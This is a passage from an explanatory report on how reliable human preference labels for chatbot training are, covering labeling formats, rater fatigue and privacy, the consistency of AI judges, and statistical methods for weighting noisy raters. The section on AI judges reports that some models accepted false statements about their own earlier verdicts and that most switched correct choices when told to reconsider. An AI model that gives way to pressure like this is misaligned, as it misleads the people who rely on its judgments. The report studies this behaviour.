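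### Which format gives the steadiest labels?

No study has compared all the common labeling formats by having the same raters repeat the same chatbot comparisons in each. The available evidence mixes self-agreement with agreement between people, and some of it comes from judgments of single words or pictures.

Raters seem about equally consistent whether they choose between two texts or score each one separately. Kreutzer and colleagues found that self-agreement was somewhat higher for comparing translations than for scoring them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement between raters, and found a kappa of 0.40 when people compared two chatbot responses directly and 0.38 when the preference was derived from separate scores. Two raters preferred opposite responses in 19% of the direct comparisons and 14% of the derived ones.

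Comparisons have a clearer advantage when raters use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both on a five-point scale and by comparing items in pairs. One rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts ranked the items more similarly when they compared them in pairs. Raters making a direct comparison don't have to agree on what a 4 means or remember what they meant by it earlier.

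**Graded choices** record more detail than two-way choices without an obvious loss of consistency. In Du's one-week repeats, the five-point scale and two-way choices were about equally consistent, and the support and opposition sliders were the most consistent. The sliders also had the highest agreement between raters, at 0.79 compared with 0.67 for two-way choices. However, only five people used each format.

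Du then trained a preference model on each kind of label. Accuracy was 74.2% with two-way choices, 75.8% with the five-point scale and 78.9% with sliders. This would be good evidence for sliders if all three models were tested on the same labels, but Du doesn't say that they were. If each model was tested on labels in its own format, steadier labels would raise its measured accuracy even if it had learned nothing more.

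**Best-worst scaling** shows the rater several items, usually four, and asks for the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst, we know the results of five of the six pairwise comparisons, all but B against C. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with a nine-point rating scale for the sentiment of 3,207 words and phrases, collecting about 64,000 judgments with each. They split each method's judgments into random halves and correlated the resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and best-worst scaling needed 30% as many judgments to reach 0.95.

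The advantage of best-worst questions was greatest for awkward phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst questions and 0.17 with ratings. However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted each best-worst question as one judgment, the same as a rating of one term, although it involves reading four terms and giving two answers. They also didn't ask workers to repeat the best-worst questions, so we don't know how consistently workers would agree with their own earlier answers.

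Four long chatbot responses are harder to compare than four words. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) gives some reason for caution about asking raters for more than one choice. Six trained raters first picked the best of five summaries, then switched to new software in which they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. Unfamiliarity with the new software explains at least part of the drop, since the raters had used the old software for six months and agreement had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 items.

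**Allowing ties** is useful because some labels have no preference behind them, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes, and a forced choice makes them look like any other label. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on 70 pairs out of 100 and none on the other 30. With forced choices, the rater would repeat about 85 answers if asked again, and 30 of the labels would be meaningless. If the rater reliably marked those 30 as ties, self-agreement would be 100% and the other 70 labels would all be informative.

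A tie option can improve the data while lowering exact self-agreement, because it lets raters waver between a tie and a preference as well as between the two responses. Developers should report the share of repeats with exactly the same answer and, separately, the share in which the rater switched from one response to the other. Switching between responses does more damage than switching to or from a tie, because it reverses the direction of training.

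Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The paper interprets this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences. The lower agreement could be partly arithmetic, since a tie can't match a group verdict in favor of one option. Either way, instructions should include examples of when a tie is appropriate.

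On this evidence, a graded comparison with a "no preference" option is the best default. It records the strength of a preference, which can't be recovered from a two-way choice, and developers can still reduce the labels to two-way choices later.

### Breaks and session limits

Raters in the TOEFL study scored more accurately on shorter shifts and sessions, so a limit of about two hours before a proper break seems sensible. The right limit for preference labels is unknown, but a developer could find it by randomly assigning raters to sessions of one, two or three hours and repeating a sample of pairs from the beginning and end of each session.

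A paid ten-minute break in every hour raises the labour cost of each label by 20% if raters work at the same speed, but more reliable labels can offset that cost. The number of labels needed grows roughly with 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so the break would pay for itself if it reduced flips from 15% to just under 12%. That reduction is plausible if the rater was tired, but unlikely if they were already fresh.

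Raters paid per comparison lose income during a break, so they have a reason to skip it or to spend it working for another company. Gooding and colleagues paid their raters a daily rate, regardless of output, to encourage careful work. They didn't compare this with payment per item, so we don't know how much it helped.

### Screening raters by mood or tiredness

A company could send raters home or give them different work when they report exhaustion or a bad mood. I think doing this for bad moods would be a mistake, because the evidence that mood changes preference labels is indirect and nobody knows which mood produces more valid labels. Users also read chatbot responses in bad moods, so a dataset from only cheerful raters could misrepresent users' preferences.

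Screening raters by mood would also stop working once they understood it, because those who needed the money would learn to report feeling fine. In a workforce like Qiu and colleagues' sample, excluding people in an unpleasant mood would remove nearly a quarter of the paid hours.

Gooding and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. All six raters wrote that a new highlighting tool was useful, but one had never used it. The researchers suspect that people may praise a tool to protect their jobs. Raters have a much stronger reason to hide a low mood if admitting it costs them a day's pay.

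Privacy is another objection. A single answer about tiredness reveals little, but months of daily answers could suggest depression, illness or trouble at home, and an employer could use them when deciding whose contract to renew. If a developer collects this information for research, the questions should be optional, and the responses should not affect pay or access to work. The developer should store the answers under a code, keep them away from managers, and delete the record linking codes to names as soon as the repeat labeling is complete.

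Tiredness is a better factor to act on because the remedy can benefit the rater. A rater who reports being exhausted could take a paid break, or stop early without losing the day's pay. The company then has less need to check the answer, though some raters will claim to be tired when they aren't.

Raters' behaviour can provide clues without asking them how they feel. Gooding and colleagues found that the number of times raters changed their top choice before submitting it was related to how well they agreed. De Langis and colleagues linked disagreement to going back and forth between the responses. These signals are probably more useful for finding hard pairs than for finding tired raters, so a developer could use them to decide which pairs need another rater. Recording them is a form of monitoring, and raters should know about it.

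### Are AI judges more consistent?

Many developers already use AI models to choose between responses. Models don't get tired, but the same model can still judge the same pair differently each time, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared the responses to each of 29 tasks 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that task. The median rate across tasks was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model's rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks.

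This "flip rate" counts how often a model departs from its usual answer, not how often two runs disagree. Two runs would disagree on between 14% and 24% of tasks, ignoring ties and depending on how unevenly the flips are spread. People reversed 32% of their choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so the models were probably steadier than the people, although the tasks were different. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely.

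Some of the flips may come from the order in which the responses were shown. Yagubyan reports randomizing that order but also describes response A as the one shown first, and GPT-4o-mini favoured A on 21 of the 29 tasks. The two descriptions can't both be right for every run, so it's unclear how much of the instability is random and how much is a preference for one side. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

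Newer models still vary in their grading. *RAR²* (2026), a study led by Tencent researchers, had three models use lists of specific criteria to grade the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times each.

| Judge | Answers whose total score changed | Average standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 1.45 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 3.06 points |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60% | 5.42 points |

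The 24% is not comparable with the 13.6% flip rate, because a total score combines many pass-or-fail verdicts and counts as changed if a single verdict changes in any of four runs. The size of the changes is more informative. GPT-6 Astra's average standard deviation includes the 76 answers whose scores never changed, so the average for the other 24 must have been about 6 points, which is large enough to reverse a close comparison.

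Developers can make an AI judge more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, by having it always choose the most likely next word, a setting called greedy decoding. In *RAR²*, this lowered the judge's agreement with human experts by more than 15% compared with letting it reason at length.

Repeated runs are a safer remedy. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. *RAR²* used repeated judgments to train language models and found that the benefit levelled off at five judgments per criterion. Going from five to seven required 40% more calls to the judge and changed the trained model's results by at most 0.54 points.

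However, running one model fifty times, like collecting fifty labels from one rater, gives a precise estimate of that judge's usual answer but doesn't reduce the difference between it and other judges' usual answers. Yagubyan's two models, made by the same company, agreed on only 76% of tasks. A developer who wants to predict human preferences also has to check the model against people, whose labels vary in the ways already described.

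Wu tested a different kind of consistency: whether AI judges stick to a choice when someone misreports it. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked them to say more about why. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

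The models could still see their own earlier answers, so most only had to look back at them. When Wu had them first give just a letter, without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six models still almost always noticed that it was false, perhaps because they reread the two responses.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. Wu correctly told each model which response it had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to the 91% in Wu's experiment with people, because the models abandoned choices that had been correctly reported to them. The 91% is the share of swaps that people didn't report when they saw a misleading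 page.

Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their first preference was weak. But he classed a preference as weak when it contradicted the dataset's human label, not when the model was unsure. So the finding may mean that models are easier to talk out of a wrong answer, which would be less worrying.

These results matter little when a program sends a judge one pair and records the reply, because nobody argues with the judge. They matter more when a person discusses the verdict with the judge or when several AI models debate before deciding. In those settings, the developer should record the judge's first verdict before anyone responds to it.

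## Can training allow for unreliable labels?

Training can allow for unreliable labels to some extent. If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. This reduces the effect of careless raters and randomly flipped labels. It doesn't correct a bias that most raters share, and it can misclassify a person with unusual but steady preferences as careless.

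### Estimating reliability without repeats

The most direct way to measure a rater's reliability is to ask the same question twice, but few datasets include repeats. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate raters' error rates without repeats. Dawid and Skene were working with patient records, which contain errors even when nobody knows the right answer.

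Their method relies on how often people agree with each other. Suppose each rater i gives the right answer with probability q_i, there are two possible answers, and the raters' errors are independent. Then for any two raters:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1) × (2q₂ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, and all three do better than chance, they must be right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. Two raters aren't enough to work out how often each is right, because 74% agreement could mean that they are right 90% and 80% of the time, or 98% and 75%.

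Real datasets have many raters who each see different items, so the calculation alternates between two steps. It first estimates the answer to each item, giving more weight to raters it currently estimates to be more reliable. It then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often they match those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The model also gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of answer, so it can represent someone who overuses "no preference".

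For preferences, the "right answer" in this calculation is a consensus among the raters, so the method doesn't measure how often people depart from their own usual answers.

### A reliability score for comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

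P(rater k prefers A to B) = η_k × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) × σ(s_B − s_A)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two responses, and η_k is the probability that rater k reports the true order. An η of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 means that the rater's choices contain no information, and 0 means that the rater always reports the reverse. This is the flip formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − η_k, for each rater. The model finds the scores and the η values together by maximizing the log-likelihood:

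Σ log[η_k × σ(s_w − s_l) + (1 − η_k) × σ(s_l − s_w)]

The sum runs over all comparisons, w is the response the rater chose and l is the other one.

Suppose rater 1 has an η of 0.95 and chooses A, while rater 2 has an η of 0.60 and chooses B. We can compare the case where A's score is high enough to win 90% of the time without flips with the case where B's is.

| | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better |
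|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Rater 2 chooses B | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Both happen | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The two votes together are about 4.4 times as likely if A is better. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model would treat them as cancelling out.

Researchers still use and extend this approach. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines the Bradley–Terry model with a Bayesian estimate of each rater's quality. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes Crowd-BT among the methods it compares.

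### Steady raters who disagree with the majority

A rater can get a low η by being inconsistent or by consistently applying a different standard from the majority. Suppose most raters prefer detailed answers but one always prefers concise ones, and the two standards conflict on 40% of pairs. If the pairs are otherwise clear, the dissenter matches the majority 60% of the time and gets an η of about 0.6. A careless rater who shares the majority's taste but flips 40% of their labels at random would get the same η. If both labeled the same pairs again, the dissenter would repeat every label, while the careless rater would repeat only 52% of them.

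If the standards conflicted on more than half of the pairs, the dissenter's η would fall below 0.5. Crowd-BT would then count each of their votes as evidence for the response they rejected.

Crowd-BT also learns almost nothing from raters who favour one side of the screen, because it gives them an η near 0.5. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) points out this problem and proposes an alternative, factorBT, which assumes that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature. Suppose a rater judges the content in half of the comparisons and picks the better response in 90% of those. In the other half, the rater clicks the left side 95% of the time. A click on the right then favours the right-hand response by odds of about 6 to 1, while a click on the left favours the left-hand one by less than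 2 to 1.

This works because the side of the screen has nothing to do with quality. Treating length the same way would be risky, because a rater who keeps choosing short responses may be tired or may prefer them.

### Reliability that changes during the day

A single η also can't represent a rater whose reliability changes during the day. Suppose a rater has an η of 0.95 in the morning and 0.65 in the afternoon, and does half of their work in each. Crowd-BT would estimate η at about 0.80. The natural weight for a vote on a clear pair is ln(η / (1 − η)), which is 2.94 for this rater's morning votes and 0.62 for their afternoon votes. The model gives every vote a weight of 1.39, which is less than half the right weight for the morning and more than twice the right weight for the afternoon.

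Bugakova and colleagues object to an earlier method that discards every label from a biased worker, because some workers are biased only when they are confused or tired. But their model, factorBT, also gives each worker fixed parameters and doesn't use the time of each label.

A natural extension is to let η depend on how long the rater has been working:

ln(η_kt / (1 − η_kt)) = α_k + β × h_kt

Here α_k sets rater k's reliability when rested, h_kt is the hours since their last break at time t, and β is the effect of each hour. With α = 2.94 and β = −0.58, η starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.86 after two hours and 0.65 after four. Other terms could represent the session, the time of day or how tired the rater reports feeling.

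To fit this model, a developer needs an ID for each rater, timestamps and a record of breaks. Several raters also have to judge each pair at different points in their sessions, with the pairs shown in random order. Otherwise a run of hard pairs in the afternoon could look like rater fatigue in the data.

Estimating β for each rater also takes a lot of labels. Even if researchers knew the right answers, they would need about 680 labels from each half of the day to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one rater's accuracy from 90% to 85%. In the two datasets described in the first section, the average rater gave about 225 and 75 labels in total. A developer would therefore have to estimate one β for all raters, or for large groups of them, even though some people tire faster than others.

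Even a well-fitted η can only represent carelessness, since lowering it moves the probability of every choice towards 50%. If tiredness makes a rater prefer short responses, they will instead choose the shorter one more often. To capture that, the rater's state has to affect the scores themselves, as in the earlier formula where mood changes how much a rater values a feature.

### Weighting labels from real raters

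Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid–Skene model to chatbot preferences. They call their method reliability-guided preference optimization. It works as follows:

1. Turn each rater's answer into a vote for A, for B or for a tie, and use the Dawid–Skene model to estimate each rater's reliability and the most probable answer for each pair.
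2. Discard the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie.
3. Train the language model directly on the remaining comparisons, giving more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree.

The third step lowers the weight of split pairs only moderately, giving an evenly split pair 0.50 and a unanimous one 0.88.

Huang and colleagues used existing human labels and didn't flip any to create artificial noise. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identifiable raters. The other, HelpSteer2, doesn't include rater identities, so the researchers treated labels in the same position in each item's list as if they came from one person. Each of these six "raters" may combine many people, so gains on this dataset are not good evidence that the method identifies unreliable individuals.

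The researchers tested the correction with three training methods, two language models and two datasets. They used three measures from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The correction improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on comparisons without a reward model, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without the correction.

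Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating reliability. When Huang and colleagues removed that step but kept the weighting, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 42.5%, lower than with ordinary DPO. When they kept the estimates but removed the weighting, it was 45.4%.

But estimating reliability also changed which pairs the model saw. The share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties, and therefore discarded, rose from 12% to 29%, so some of the gain may come from removing close calls. When Huang and colleagues removed the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident, the model reached 45.2%. That is close to the full method's score on this benchmark, though the full method was further ahead on AlpacaEval 2.

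The reliability estimates were also poor for raters with few labels. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but Huang and colleagues found that most of those below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who excluded everyone with a low score would therefore exclude some raters because they had labelled few items.

### Judging raters by their own other labels

In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) try to remove inconsistent raters without removing those who consistently disagree with others. They show a language model ten of a rater's labels and ask it to predict the rest. If the model predicts them poorly, they treat the rater as inconsistent and remove all of that person's labels. A rater with unusual views can stay if the model predicts their labels well enough.

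The labels were real people's judgments of whether online comments were offensive, not preference labels. Some of the raters the method flagged do look careless. One marked as offensive a comment that said it was amazing to see former students continue their passion for the arts, but accepted another that contained a racial slur.

Dutta and colleagues compared their method with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by how much they agree with others. After removing the low-scoring raters, they tested how well a language model predicted the majority label within each political group. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms. On one dataset, both methods kept about 70% of raters, and F1 scores were about 0.03 higher with Dutta and colleagues' method. On the other dataset, they were 0.10 to 0.17 higher.

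This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same language model was used to choose the raters and was then tested on their labels. Removing raters whose labels the model predicted poorly should make the remaining labels easier for it to predict, even if the removed raters were perfectly consistent. As with the removal of inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, the change doesn't show that the new labels are better.

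Decisions about whether to remove individual raters are also uncertain. In the first dataset, each rater typically labelled only 20 comments, which leaves ten for the test. If the model could predict 70% of a rater's labels in the long run, its accuracy on ten labels would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions depend on the number of labels and that the language model's own biases may affect who gets removed.

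The idea could still suit preference data, where some raters make hundreds of comparisons. It would be more convincing if repeated comparisons showed that the raters it flags reverse more of their own labels than other raters do.

### Flips that depend on the text

A rater's reliability can also vary with the text, since two long responses are harder to compare than two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give every comparison its own flip rate. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts the flip rate ε from features such as the responses' lengths and how surprising the language model finds them. It then trains the model to minimize:

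−log[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability that the recorded choice is the true preference. Training alternates between improving the flip predictions and improving the language model. If ε is 0.5, the method ignores the label. If ε is higher, it can train the model towards the rejected response.

The gains are very large, but the added flips were artificial. This table shows accuracy on UltraFeedback for a small model, Pythia-1B:

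| Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests that the flips were easy to recognize. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a formula based on text features, and FA-DPO uses the same type of formula to find them. Real raters' errors are unlikely to follow such a formula so closely.

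The row without added flips is a better guide to ordinary data. It shows a gain of 4.8 points over DPO, but the rate at which the trained model's answers beat those of its starting version was almost unchanged, at 66.9% compared with 67.0%. UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI model, so even this row provides little evidence about human raters.

Flipped labels can also look like a weak preference. Suppose raters choose the longer response 60% of the time when the lengths differ a lot. Perhaps 60% of people really prefer it, or perhaps 90% do and raters flip 37.5% of their labels. Single labels fit both explanations, so the one a method infers depends on its assumptions. Having raters judge the same pairs again would help distinguish them, because people with a settled taste would repeat their choices, while raters who flipped 37.5% of their labels would repeat only about 53%.

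An earlier approach replaces the usual all-or-nothing target with a soft label, such as a 70% chance that A is better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, calculated soft labels from the average gap between the scores that ten reward models gave the two responses. A gap of zero gives a target of 50%, and a strongly negative gap reverses the label.

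They used real human labels from the Bai dataset and a summarization dataset. On the Bai data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked and then declined as training continued, while the accuracy of the model with soft labels stayed stable. The resulting chatbot's score on MT-bench, a test marked out of ten, rose from 5.82 to 6.32. Reversing the labels that the ten models contradicted most strongly gave a score of 6.22, so the soft labels may have added little.

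A developer who has collected repeat judgments can set soft labels without ten extra models. Reasonable targets, based on the self-agreement rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would be about 85% for a response marked "much better" and 70% for one marked "slightly better", if we ignore ties.

### Discarding the doubtful labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used the simpler method of dropping the less consistent mild preferences, which left 291 of 673 preferences. Its reward model then predicted 72.8% of choices by people who weren't in its training data, compared with 59.6% for the best AI judge.

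The paper describes this as approaching the participants' self-agreement of 73.9%, but the upper limit is nearer the 85% estimated earlier. The 72.8% also comes from clear pairs only, so it doesn't measure how the model would do on close calls.

We can roughly estimate how much information the filter discarded. The earlier formula for the number of labels suggests that a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which equals 2 × self-agreement − 1. By this measure, a firm preference has a value of 0.48 and a mild one 0.17, so the 382 mild preferences together held about a third of the information. This estimate ignores ties and relies on a small repeat test, but it suggests that a developer should usually give mild preferences less weight instead of discarding them.

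Close calls teach the reward model that two responses are about equally good, so filtering them out may lead it to exaggerate small differences. Filtering would also give people who readily say "much better" more influence than people who choose their words cautiously.

An experiment with simulated movement shows that training only on clear labels can work poorly. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people compare each pair of clips of a simulated figure trying to stand, walk or run. They then trained the figure on 100 pairs, chosen in one of three ways. A score of 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

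| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and about as well for running. The high-agreement pairs may have been too alike for the figure to learn much from them.

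However, Metcalf and colleagues filtered by agreement between people and trained on the majority view of 50 raters, which already removes most random flips. Filtering might help more when each pair has a single noisy label. The comparison also covered only the first round of training, when the figure's movements were mostly random. But Wang and colleagues found something similar with text, where training only on the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences did not produce the best reward model.

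A filter can also target contradictory labels instead of close calls. Pan and colleagues have the reward model ignore a set share of the labels, the ones that conflict most with the labels of similar texts. The developer has to choose this share, and Pan and colleagues' estimates of the noise in public datasets range from 1.4% to 47.8%.

### Biases that most raters share

These methods can reduce the influence of a rater who clicks at random, and they can allow for flipped labels if the assumed flip rate is roughly right. They use the other labels to find errors, so they fail when most of the labels are wrong in the same way.

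Suppose four of the five raters on a project are under stress, which reverses their usual answer on 30% of pairs in favour of warm but vague responses, and the fifth is calm. Apart from the stress, all five have a 10% flip rate. The consensus follows the stressed majority, so the four get an η of about 0.90, while the calm rater matches the consensus on only 66% of pairs and gets 0.66. Each stressed rater's vote then has more than three times the weight of the calm rater's, so the correction makes the bias worse.

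The other methods would not help much either. The stressed raters are predictable, so a self-consistency test would keep them. Ten reward models trained on their labels would all learn to favour warmth, and soft labels would then encode a strong preference for it. An agreement filter would keep the pairs on which the stressed raters agreed.

A model can correct a shared bias only if it has some information about the bias from elsewhere. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) deals with a related problem by assuming that evaluators may implicitly favour items from one group. To correct for a state such as stress, a developer could record each rater's state, estimate how it changes their preference for warmth, and then calculate the scores for an unstressed rater. This requires labels from both stressed and calm people, preferably the same people at different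 times. If everyone is under the same stress throughout the project, the developer can't separate its effect from the raters' usual preferences.
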